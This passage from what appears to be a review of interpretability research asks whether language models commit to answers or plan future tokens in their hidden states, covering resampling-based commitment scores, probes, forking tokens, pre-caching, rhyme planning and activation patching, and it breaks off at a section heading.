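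The results on length conflict more directly. Xu and colleagues found that early states predicted reasoning length poorly on most tasks, with exceptions such as Parity, where longer inputs require longer reasoning. Their Qwen3-32B reasoning averaged more than 10,000 characters, which leaves plenty of room for detours and corrections. Merzouk and colleagues studied much shorter answers, but their probe's error on natural-language tasks was still only 12% to 43% lower than that of a constant guess. Dong and colleagues used greedy decoding, which removes the variation between samples and should make length easier to predict.

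## Measuring commitment by sampling many continuations

A probe may score lower on text further ahead simply because that text is less settled. Sampling many continuations from the same prefix measures how settled it is.

### From samples to a commitment score

The researcher stops the model at step t, has it finish the text many times from that prefix, and records the outcome each time. The entropy of these outcomes, Hₜ, is the uncertainty that remains. If H₀ is the entropy at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, then commitment at step t is

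Cₜ = 1 − Hₜ / H₀.

Commitment is 0 if the text so far has removed no uncertainty, and 1 if every continuation gives the same outcome. It is negative if the outcome has become less certain since the start, and undefined if the prompt alone settles it.

Suppose a prompt asks what a shirt cost before a 20% discount brought it down to $40. Dividing 40 by 0.8 gives the right answer, $50, while multiplying 40 by 1.2 gives a tempting wrong one, $48. The table shows invented probabilities for four possible answers.

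| Text so far | $48 | $50 | $32 | $60 | Entropy (bits) | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1.75 | 0.00 |
| "To find the original price, we" | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.14 | 0.35 |
| The same, plus "divide" | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| The same, plus "40 by 0.8 to get 50" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The word "divide" raises commitment from 0.35 to 0.86. If the model had instead picked "multiply", which was equally likely, commitment would have risen just as much, but toward $48.

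The score therefore doesn't show which answer is ahead. A model could switch from 97% for one answer to 97% for another without its commitment score changing. For this reason, *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) tracks the probability of every answer. It defines the commitment time as the earliest point after which one answer's probability stays at or above 80% until the end.

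### Too few continuations

The plug-in entropy of a small sample is too low on average, so commitment looks too high if H₀ is accurate. Suppose a prompt has 100 equally likely answers, and the text so far has narrowed them to 20. The true commitment is 1 − 4.32/6.64 = 0.35. Ten continuations give an average of 2.91 bits for Hₜ, so commitment looks like about 0.56. If the researcher also uses ten continuations for H₀, that estimate averages 3.23 bits instead of 6.64, and commitment looks like about 0.10.

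Ten continuations that all agree are weak evidence that the outcome is settled. A model that gives a different answer 10% of the time will produce ten matching answers in 35% of such samples. The 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of any other answer is 26% after ten matching continuations and 3% after 100.

In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) measured this bias in five models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. They grouped answers by meaning and found that the plug-in entropy estimate from ten answers was, on average, lower than a reference value from 100. Their correction estimates how many meanings have not appeared yet, partly from the number that appeared only once. The correction cut the mean squared error by more than half for every model on biomedical questions, many of which have several acceptable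 answers.

Sampling noise can also make commitment appear later than it was. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues drew 16 continuations every 16 tokens, so an answer needed 13 of the 16 to pass their 80% threshold. An answer with a true probability of 90% would miss that threshold at about 7% of checkpoints. In a 240-token trace with 16 checkpoints, it would miss at least once about two thirds of the time. The measured commitment time would then be too late, or undefined if the miss came at the last checkpoint.

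### A ceiling for every probe

Resampling also gives an upper limit on how well any probe can perform. Because the state contains no information that the prefix lacks, any probe's expected loss at a given prefix is at least Hₜ. Across many prefixes, a probe can recover at most H(Y) minus the average Hₜ, and its accuracy can be at most the average probability of the most likely outcome. In the shirt example, a probe's expected accuracy is at most 49% at "we" and 97% one token later.

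If a probe clearly beats this ceiling, something is wrong with the comparison. There may be leakage, for example if the researcher took the state one position too late, after the model had already picked "divide". The probe and the ceiling may also refer to different distributions, as when the probe's targets come from greedy decoding and the ceiling from random sampling. Selecting traces by their endings also causes a mismatch. If a researcher discards every trace with a wrong answer, a probe at "we" can predict $50 perfectly.

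Sampling too few continuations can't explain why a probe exceeds the estimated ceiling. It makes the estimate of Hₜ too low and the leading answer look too common, and both errors raise the estimated ceiling. But a probe can exceed the ceiling by chance on a small test set.

The ceiling also depends on temperature, a setting that divides the model's scores before they become probabilities. Suppose the model assigns 80% to "divide" and 20% to "multiply" at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the split becomes 94 to 6, and at 2 it becomes 67 to 33. The hidden state stays the same because temperature acts only after the network has run. Across sixteen models and four sets of questions, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found that higher temperatures delayed commitment. A probe's targets and its ceiling therefore need the same sampling settings, and commitment scores from studies with different settings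 are not directly comparable.

### Forking tokens

In real text, commitment can jump at a single token, as it does at "divide". Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) called these forking tokens in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* and searched for them in GPT-3.5's output. They had the model answer a question with greedy decoding. At each position in the answer, they tried every token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten tokens, and sampled 30 continuations from each. They used a second model to extract the final answers and a statistical test to look for sudden changes in their distribution. Analyzing one response took about a million tokens, so they used only 30 questions for each of seven tasks.

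One question depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most probable until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia". Nearly all the probability then moved to Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. The share of questions with at least one sudden change ranged from zero on a coin-flip task to 63% on a task of joining the last letters of names. Some changes came at tokens that seem unimportant, such as an opening parenthesis in a math solution.

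The paper's formulas also weight each sampled continuation by its own probability. This counts the probability twice, because likely continuations already appear more often in the sample. Suppose a model reaches answer A through one continuation with probability 0.5, and answer B through 50 continuations with probability 0.01 each. The two answers are equally likely, so 30 samples should contain about 15 of each. With the extra weights, A would get about 98% of the total, whereas a simple count would give each answer about half.

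Many of the smaller movements in such curves are probably noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 continuations per token from Llama-3-8B on two questions, and 200 on a larger set. Curves that looked jagged with 20 samples became smooth except at the forks. The differences between repeated estimates shrank with the square root of the number of samples, as expected for independent draws. With 30 samples, the estimate of a probability of 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.09. A movement of that size is therefore weak evidence of a fork, but the jump to Mia Sara is much too large to be noise.

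*Forking Fast* also introduces a smoothing method that combines samples from neighboring positions between forks. With five samples at every fourth token, this method was as accurate as raw estimates from five times as many samples. At the largest forks, however, it did slightly worse than the raw estimates, so extra samples are most useful near a suspected fork.

Just before "Mia", a probe could at best have recovered the odds for each actress. In the 2024 paper, Bigelow and colleagues suggest that language models may decide what to say as they go, while people usually plan to some degree. But a model with a complete plan for each actress would produce the same curve, so forks don't rule out planning.

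### Forced answers

Free resampling takes a lot of compute, so many studies interrupt the reasoning and make the model answer immediately. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) adds an end-of-thinking marker and the beginning of an answer after each step. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's ability to give the correct answer at some point from its commitment to an answer. Its forced-answer test excludes continuations that resume the calculation, whereas free resampling would keep them as part of the model's normal behavior.

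Resampling continuations and forcing an early answer can give opposite results. In the parity task, a model that counts reliably will reach the right answer from any midpoint, so resampled continuations agree from the start. But if the model has to answer halfway through the count, it may do no better than chance.

A forced answer can also be a guess that the model later changes. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning and often found confident guesses that differed from the final answer. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence that raises the model's confidence the most. For gpt-oss-20b on math problems, the median rise at this sentence was 4.6 times the next largest. The boundary typically came 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning for one Gemma model, and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b.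 However, they excluded traces in which reasoning raised confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5, which makes large jumps more likely in the remaining traces.

Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. But when they altered half the numbers in that later text, 28% of gpt-oss-20b's answers to a set of competition problems changed. Errors in the later reasoning could therefore affect the answer even if that reasoning was unnecessary.

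### Hidden states before and after a fork

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether hidden states encode the distribution of answers estimated by resampling. They resampled Llama-3.2-3B's responses to ten algebra questions, then trained linear probes to predict the distribution of final answers from the hidden state at each token. They scored the probes by the KL divergence between the predicted and sampled distributions. A probe's loss is this divergence plus the entropy of the sampled distribution, so a score of zero would mean that the probe had reached the lowest possible loss.

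| Predictor | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 0.85 |
| Probe on Gemma-2-2B reading the same text | 0.19 |
| Probe on Llama's own states | 0.11 |

The probe on Gemma's states achieved about 90% of the improvement that the probe on Llama's own states did. The remaining gap may reflect information about Llama's later output that is not in the text. But Llama is also the larger model, so it may just be better at the algebra.

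The data split adds to the doubt, because Zur and colleagues tested the probes on held-out tokens that apparently came from the same responses as the training tokens. The answer distribution barely changes between forks, so a probe could score well just by detecting whether a token came before or after a fork. A baseline that uses only the token's position would show how much of the result this explains.

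In a second experiment, they tried to steer the model toward a chosen answer. They averaged the hidden states from 500 responses that ended in that answer, subtracted the average from 500 that did not, and added the difference to the model's hidden state at one token and every later one. On a question about profit and loss, steering toward "3% profit" worked fairly well until the model wrote "loss" at token 114, and almost never worked afterward. Steering success at each position correlated with the target answer's probability without steering. With both quantities on log scales, the correlation was 0.57 on this question and averaged 0.64 across four questions.

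Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best while the model is still uncertain. The sharp drop after "loss" fits that conclusion, but the text already written could also explain it. Once the model has written "loss", an answer of "3% profit" contradicts it, so steering has to overcome the written words as well as any commitment in the state.

### Predicting success

An early prediction can succeed because the text has already settled the outcome, because the problem's difficulty makes the outcome predictable, or because the model's state reveals a choice that a reader of the text would miss. Only the third case counts as latent commitment.

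A probe that predicts whether an answer will be correct may be detecting how difficult the problem is. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict the correctness of intermediate answers in models' reasoning. For an 8-billion-parameter model on competition math, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way to the next intermediate answer, 69% halfway there, and 79% at its peak. They did not test a text-only baseline, so the early predictions may mostly separate easy problems from hard ones.

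*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* predicted correctness from a few general features of how a model's uncertainty changes over a trace, such as its slope, and reached an AUROC of up to 0.807. This prediction does not require knowing which answer the model will give.

In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran Llama-3.1-70B as a search agent ten times on each of 100 questions. The agent was right every time on 64 questions and wrong every time on 23, so its usual result on a question was nearly enough to predict the result of any run. Linear probes could not predict whether an individual run would be correct (AUROC 0.34 to 0.56), which Mehta and Datta attribute to this lack of variation between runs.

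Mehta and Datta mainly studied premature commitment, in which an agent settles on an interpretation too early to use later evidence. They measured how similar the hidden states were across runs of the same question. At the fourth step, greater similarity correlated with less variation in run length (−0.35). But the similarity of the retrieved text predicted this variation better (−0.63), and controlling for it removed the association with hidden-state similarity. Runs that read the same documents have similar prefixes, so we would expect their hidden states to be similar. Mehta and Datta acknowledge that their measure detects stable behavior and cannot show that a commitment was premature.

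Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, studied longer tasks, using 22,714 runs in which two models edited real software. They used linear probes to predict whether the program would pass its tests, either now or a given number of steps later. For one model, Laguna-XS.2, AUROC on the two benchmarks was about 0.77 and 0.82 for the current program, 0.55 and 0.65 for the program 25 steps later, and 0.52 and 0.60 for the program 50 steps later. Silva and colleagues conclude that the agents anticipate their programs up to about 25 steps ahead.

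However, the program often doesn't change in that time. The median run had 52 steps and only two edits, and each program kept its label until the next edit. If two edits fall at random in a 52-step run, about 65% of positions have no edit in the next 10 steps, and 27% have none in the next 25. The horizon tests used longer runs, so their exact shares would differ. Even after an edit, a failing program often still fails. A probe that reads only the current program's status could therefore appear to predict the future.

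Silva and colleagues kept all runs of a task on the same side of the split, so the probes could not memorize tasks. But a probe could still recognize hard tasks, which may explain why some scores stay above chance even 50 steps ahead. Their only control used shuffled labels, which cannot detect either problem. A stronger test would include only cases where the program's status later changes, and would give a text-only predictor the current test results.

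### Which designs can identify a hidden choice

Resampling continuations from a prefix measures how settled the outcome is, and a good reader can then show how much of that is visible in the text. Comparing prefixes from the same question removes the effect of differences in question difficulty.

| Study | Resampling from each prefix | Comparison with the text | Comparison within a question |
|---|---|---|---|
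| Bigelow and colleagues (2024) | Yes | None, and no probe | Yes |
| Zur and colleagues | Yes | Second model's states | Yes, within one response |
| Boppana and colleagues | No, forced answers | Second model reading the text | No |
| Zhang and colleagues (2025) | No | None | No |
| Silva and colleagues | No | None | No |
| Mehta and Datta | No, repeated whole runs | Similarity of retrieved text | Yes |

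Of these designs, only Zur and colleagues' could in principle identify a hidden choice, but its advantage over the second model is small and comes from ten responses. Boppana and colleagues found a much larger gap on recall questions, but their forced answers were also accurate from the start, which suggests that the model could already answer from the question alone. Resampling would show whether the model could still have reached a different answer, but Boppana and colleagues warn that a thorough analysis of this kind can take a prohibitive amount of compute for models of that size.

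## Training experiments and interventions: is the encoded future used?

Even if a probe predicts a model's future behavior better than a good reader of the text does, it doesn't show why training put that information in the model's state or whether the model uses it. Researchers have studied the first question by changing how models learn, and the second by altering hidden states while a model writes.

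### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, offer two explanations for why a state predicts tokens beyond the next one. The first is pre-caching, in which the model computes something now because it will help later, even if it is irrelevant to the next token. The second is breadcrumbs, in which the features that best predict the next token also happen to help with later ones. For example, in "Madison Square Garden is located in", a state that represents New York City helps the model write "New" and also makes "York" predictable, even if the model did nothing to prepare for "York".

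Next-token training can produce pre-caching because later positions read earlier hidden states through attention. Let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j, and let θᵢ be the weights as the model uses them at position i. The training signal is the sum of the gradients ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ over all positions i and all j ≥ i. The terms with j = i improve the prediction at position i, while those with j > i change what position i computes to lower the loss at a later position.

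Wu and colleagues remove the terms with j > i and call the result myopic training. Training can still change how a later position uses the earlier hidden states, but the loss at that position no longer affects how the earlier positions compute them. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best ordinary one.

The first experiment uses a task that rewards pre-caching. Each position n receives a random number xₙ and a coin flip that determines the target output. The target is usually xₙ, but with probability p it is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer network can compute this sum easily if every position computes its own sine in advance, but computing ten sines at once in the last layer is much harder.

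The ordinary networks computed the sines in advance. Linear probes found sin(10xₙ) in the first layer at position n, and the probes couldn't have computed it, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear correlation. When p was 1%, any given sine had a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of never being needed, but the network computed it anyway. Its loss, divided by p, was 0.096. The myopic network's was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

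Ordinary text gave a very different result. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design on passages of 64 tokens.

| Network | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Myopic, reading the ordinary network's past states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowered the ordinary network's loss by 2.05 nats. It lowered the myopic network's loss by 1.93 nats, or 94% as much, even though nothing in that network's training rewarded preparing for later tokens. The third network read the ordinary network's past states but had to predict only the current token, and its loss was just 0.02 nats lower than the ordinary network's. Preparing for later tokens therefore makes the ordinary network only slightly worse at predicting the current one. These results favor the breadcrumbs hypothesis, although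 64-token passages offer little opportunity to prepare far ahead.

The gap grew with size in the Pythia family of models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues conclude that larger models do some pre-caching. But their dataset was too small to train the larger models from scratch, so they started every model from its ordinary trained version. Part of the gap may exist because the models had relied on pre-caching and hadn't fully adjusted to working without it.

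### Features that serve later tokens

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third explanation, circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that helps at some positions will also appear at positions where it has no use.

They traced all three causes in a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The loss on the next move had no detectable influence on how well the network represented squares that didn't yet affect which moves were legal. The losses on later moves and the shared weights did influence it, so the network's representation of those squares was partly pre-cached.

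On children's stories, Rofin and colleagues' tiny myopic models had a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for ordinary ones. This gap of 0.76 is six times the one Wu and colleagues found with a larger network. It is only weak evidence that the smaller models pre-cache more, which would contradict the trend with size, because the two groups used different versions of myopic training. As Rofin and colleagues describe theirs, later losses also can't train the weights that turn past hidden states into keys and values, the vectors that attention reads, whereas Wu and colleagues left those weights trainable. A model that can't learn how to read past hidden states will do worse even if it never needed to prepare anything for later tokens.

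In the stories, probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from myopic and ordinary models, so these features depended little on later losses. Pre-caching did matter for a feature that recorded a token's position in the original story.

Rofin and colleagues then tested whether pre-cached features explain lookahead in Gemma 2 2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many features, few of which are active at once. They removed each feature at one position and divided the total change in the predictions for later tokens by the change in the prediction for the next token. A high ratio suggests the feature mainly helps predict later tokens. They also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places ahead and measured how closely each feature's direction matched the directions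 those maps used.

The correlation was negative for every map, meaning that features that mainly affected later tokens tended to contribute less to lookahead than features that mainly affected the next one. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. However, the ratio describes only the finished model and may not reflect the whole course of training.

A feature can also matter for later text without predicting a particular word. The features with the most extreme ratios were often related to code and formal structure. For example, a feature that records an open bracket affects everything up to the closing one, but doesn't reveal which token comes five places later. A probe trained to predict specific later tokens can therefore miss pre-caching, and it can also succeed when no pre-caching has occurred.

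### Choosing "a" or "an"

Knowing why a feature developed doesn't show what it does on a given prompt. Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. A representation must cause the model to write a particular later word (forward planning), and it must also shape the words leading up to that word (backward planning). A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word is "is" whatever the capital, so this would be forward planning only.

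The choice between "a" and "an" tests both conditions. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose the article before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 458 such descriptions, 105 of which called for "an". Every model got more than 80% of the "a" cases right, but only the largest did so for "an". The two smallest always chose "a". Even the smaller models often wrote the expected noun when given the correct article, which means that many of the failures weren't due to an inability to produce the noun.

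To find the cause, they used transcoders, which break part of each layer's computation into sparse features. They found features for the coming noun, such as "accountant", that were active before the article. When they set these features to zero in cases the model had gotten right, the probability of "an" fell. When they multiplied them by five in cases it had gotten wrong, the probability rose sharply, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying random features didn't help. The "a" cases hardly changed, probably because the models produce "a" by default, without needing the noun features.

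The "accountant" features raise the score of "an" largely through other features that promote the article, rather than directly. When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, leaving only direct effects, the interventions became much weaker. They got similar results for "is" and "are", where small models wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". The same approach mostly failed for the Spanish articles "el" and "la", because the models had few features for the coming noun.

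Kim and Lee's *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (September 2026) found the same kind of anticipation in other models. They fitted a linear map from the state just before the article to the final-layer state one token later, from which the model predicts the word after the article. In three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, the correct word was among the map's top five guesses about 90% of the time at the best layer. The map did much worse at randomly chosen positions.

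They then changed the part of the state that corresponded to the coming word's first sound. This switched the article between "a" and "an" in 84% to 90% of cases at the best layer. They had learned the sound direction from ordinary words, but it also correctly classified nearly all the exceptions, such as "hour" and "unique", so it wasn't just tracking spelling.

A Qwen model of similar size always chose "a" in Hanna and Ameisen's test, which required it to work out the noun from a description. Kim and Lee's models had an easier test, because Kim and Lee kept only Wikipedia passages in which the model had correctly predicted both the article and the word after it.

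The steering result also has a simpler possible explanation. Just before the model writes the article, a late layer already represents it. Because "an" implies a vowel sound, the map's prediction of the coming sound could be partly based on the article. Changing that direction would then change the article directly, even if the model had not predicted the noun. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their method doesn't identify the exact computations. Hanna and Ameisen's frozen-feature test makes this explanation less likely for their own results, but that test used different models and features.

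### A readable animal with little effect

Both "a" and "an" come immediately before the noun, so these results concern a very short horizon. Dong and colleagues had claimed a longer one when they predicted the animal in a story from the state at the end of the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen repeated this test and added an intervention. Their prompts gave the first sentence of a story and asked for one more that introduced an animal. On Llama-3 8B, a probe that chose among the four most common animals reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.)

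They then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, and replaced the first prompt's activations at its last position, in every layer, with those of the second. If that position determined the animal, the story should contain the second prompt's animal. This happened in under 10% of cases for every model tested, and in more than 70% the animal didn't change.

The patch replaced everything at one position but left the rest of the prompt unchanged. Later tokens could still attend to the original first sentence, so the animal could still depend on it. The result is good evidence that the last position doesn't control the animal by itself. But the whole prompt could already have made one animal very likely, so the result doesn't show that the animal was still undecided. Hanna and Ameisen note that if several features determined the animal, an intervention would have to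 change all of them.

They also saw no sign of backward planning in the sentences. In one example, the model wrote "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives fit many other animals.

### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets let a model plan further ahead, because the rhyme comes at the end of a line. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, studied them in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Hanna and Ameisen based their two conditions on this work. Given a first line ending in "had to grab it", Claude wrote the second line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line.

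When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the words leading up to the rhyme changed to suit "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", Claude wrote a different line that ended in "green". They inserted the "rabbit" or "green" features while Claude wrote 25 other poems, and the line ended with the matching word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, steering had an effect only at the line break. These results meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some features, or Claude may not always plan.

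Qwen-3 models showed much less backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the largest normally rhymed about 60% of the time. To test whether the earlier words of the second line prepared for the new rhyme, they removed that line's last word and had the steered model supply one. The model was no more likely to produce the new rhyme after a line written under steering than after the original line.

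Even the forward planning here is modest. The word to rhyme with ends the first line, so features for its sound describe text that already exists. These features cause the later rhyme, as the first condition requires, but the model may not have chosen a rhyming word until shortly before writing it. In a few couplets, however, Hanna and Ameisen found features for specific upcoming words. When they activated these features in prose, larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the word, such as "in the night".

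In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used linear probes to look for the rhyme word in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. The probes could predict the word from the state at the line break. In the largest model of each family, the probes were clearly more accurate there than at the first word of the second line.

As a control, Ma and Rui trained similar probes on general text. These did no better than guessing common tokens when predicting eight tokens ahead. The rhyme word, which came about eight tokens after the line break on average, was much easier to predict. This shows that the couplet result isn't a general property of hidden states, but not that the state holds information about the rhyme beyond what the text already gives. Anyone who reads a first line ending in "fright" can guess that the second may end in "night" or "light".

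They then used activation patching. They ran two versions of a first line, one ending in "fright" and the other in "fear", and copied the state at one position from the second run into the first. They counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear". The table shows the result when they replaced the state at all layers at that position, averaged over five pairs of lines.

| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
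|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the effect at the line break peaked at 63%, in layer 33. The effect at the rhyme word dropped sharply around layer 30, which suggests that the model had copied the rhyme to the line break by then. The other 13 models apparently continued to rely on the rhyme word, even when a probe could find the rhyme at the line break.

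The high score for the rhyme word in Gemma-3-27B doesn't contradict this. Patching the rhyme word also changes the model's state at the line break, because the model computes that state from the rhyme word.

Ma and Rui got the same pattern by steering with average differences between rhyme families. They also cite Maar and colleagues (2026), who found by steering that most open models with up to 30 billion parameters keep the rhyme at the last word. Size alone doesn't explain why Gemma-3-27B is the exception, since Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large. Ma and Rui didn't test for backward planning, so even in Gemma the result covers only the rhyme, not the words before it.

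### How patching can mislead

A patch can fail to change the output because the model has another copy of the information. Suppose three parts of a network each encode the rhyme, and the output follows the majority. Replacing any one of them doesn't change the output, even though the three together determine the rhyme.

Ma and Rui looked for the attention heads in Gemma-3-27B, the parts of a layer that move information between positions, that carried the rhyme to the line break. Replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect, so testing heads only one at a time would not have found them. Ma and Rui ranked the heads by how strongly each attended from the line break to the rhyme word. Replacing the top three together still did almost nothing, but replacing the top five redirected 46% of the rhymes. In a stricter test, the changed rhyme word could act only through those five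 heads. It redirected 57% of the rhymes, about nine tenths of the 63% redirected by replacing the whole state. Replacing random sets of heads had no effect.

Redundancy also limits what can be concluded from the negative results for the other models. After a patch at the line break, later positions can still attend to the original rhyme word. The near-zero scores show that the patched line break can't override that word, but the line break could still contribute in normal use, when both encode the same rhyme.

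A patch can also change the output only because it puts the network into a state that the network never enters by itself. Multiplying a feature by five or seven may push it beyond its usual range, and strong steering made some of Jung and colleagues' stories incoherent. Copying a state from a real run avoids extreme values but still creates an unusual combination, such as a line break that encodes "fear" after a line that ends in "fright". Ma and Rui acknowledge that the representation at the line break might influence the output only when someone inserts it.

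Their controls address part of this problem. Replacing a state with zeros, or with a state from an unrelated sentence, didn't produce the other rhyme. The effect therefore depends on which word the inserted state came from, not on general disruption. But they report these controls only for the rhyme word, and the disputed effect occurs at the line break.

Another weakness is the small number of prompts. The 63% comes from 20 completions for each of five pairs of lines, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. If all 100 completions were independent, the 95% interval would be about 54% to 72%. Ma and Rui resampled whole pairs instead and got 48% to 78%, but five pairs are few even for that method. The 63% is also the highest score among 62 layers, and choosing the highest raises the figure slightly. The contrast with the other models still holds, since their scores at the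 line break were close to zero, but the exact percentage, and perhaps the set of five heads, could change with other couplets.

### Information flow

Patching results are usually percentages of changed outputs, which are hard to compare with a probe's score in bits. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, define a causal version of mutual information that allows the comparison. They argue that earlier measures of the "flow" of information are essentially correlational. Their own measure, information flow, replaces observation with intervention. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) gives the formula, written here for a state S and an outcome Y:

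I(S → Y) = Σₛ p(s) Σᵧ p(y | do(s)) log₂ [ p(y | do(s)) / Σₛ′ p(s′) p(y | do(s′)) ].

The notation do(s) means that the researcher sets the state to s, regardless of the text. Replacing every do(s) with an ordinary observation of s gives the mutual information, I(S; Y).

Suppose a first line ends equally often in one of two words, and the second line always rhymes with that word. The state at the line break always holds a perfect copy of the rhyme. Consider three models that behave identically in normal use:

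- The first ignores the line break and reads the rhyme from the word.
- The second reads it only from the line break.
- The third follows the line break 60% of the time and the word 40% of the time, at random.

| Model reads the rhyme from | Mutual information, line break and rhyme | Flow from the line break | Flow from the word | Flow from the word, line break held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
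| The line break | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Either, at random | 1 bit | 0.28 bits | 1 bit | 0.24 bits |

A perfect probe at the line break would score 1 bit for all three models, but information flow differs between them. For the third model, suppose the researcher forces the line break to hold the first rhyme. The output follows the line break 60% of the time and the word the other 40%, and the word indicates the first rhyme in half of all lines. The first rhyme therefore appears with probability 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The entropy of an 80–20 split is 0.72 bits, so the flow is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits.

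The flow from the word is 1 bit in every row because changing the word also changes the copy at the line break. To isolate the direct effect, the researcher has to hold the line break fixed. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) generalizes this requirement to fixing all the other sources, or at least enough of them to block every indirect path. In a transformer with redundant copies, that could mean fixing many states.

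Flows also don't add up the way mutual information does. In the third model, the word and the line break together determine the rhyme, so their joint flow is 1 bit. But the flow from the line break plus the flow from the word with the line break held fixed is only 0.51 bits. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) explains that this measure has no chain rule because it uses interventions, and proposes an alternative that has one. *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) describes another causal measure, based on how much an intervention changes entropy, which can give different values. Anyone reporting a causal value in bits therefore needs to say which measure they used.

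Activation patching can estimate information flow if the researcher draws the inserted states at random. In each trial, the researcher picks two prompts independently, inserts the model's state from the first into its run on the second, and samples a continuation. The researcher then records the first prompt's own outcome and the outcome of the patched run. The mutual information between these two outcomes is a lower bound on the flow, because the first prompt can affect the patched continuation only through the inserted state. For example, if the outcome is one of two equally common rhymes, a match in 80% of trials would give 0.28 bits.

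Ma and Rui's 63% doesn't convert this way, because they always paired lines with different rhymes, and some of the new lines may have rhymed with neither word. In a random design, some pairs will share a rhyme, and those trials have to be counted.

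## A complete measurement worked through with numbers

Resampling, probing and patching measure different things, so a full measurement uses all three on the same prompts. The example below and its results are invented. A language model writes short detective stories in which one of four suspects (the butler, the cook, the gardener or the niece) has stolen a necklace, and the last paragraph names the thief. Across many stories, each suspect is guilty equally often, so the outcome has 2 bits of entropy. A researcher wants to know how much the model's state encodes about the thief after 200 tokens of the story, when about 600 tokens remain.

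### Fixing the question

Before collecting data, the researcher fixes the outcome (the named thief), the position (the 200th token) and the sampling settings (a temperature of 1, with no tokens excluded). A lower temperature would make the endings less noisy, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering it unless the aim is to study the model at the new setting. Lowering it here would change the result, because greedy decoding (temperature 0) would name the same thief every time the model continued a given prefix.

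The researcher also decides in advance which readers of the text to compare with the state. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) recommends stating this comparison before looking at any probe scores.

The model then writes 24,000 stories, each from a different prompt. The researcher uses 20,000 for training, 2,000 for choosing the layer and other settings, and 2,000 for the final test. In this example, every story names one thief. A real experiment would need a fifth category for stories that name nobody, because discarding them would select stories by their endings.

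### The ceiling

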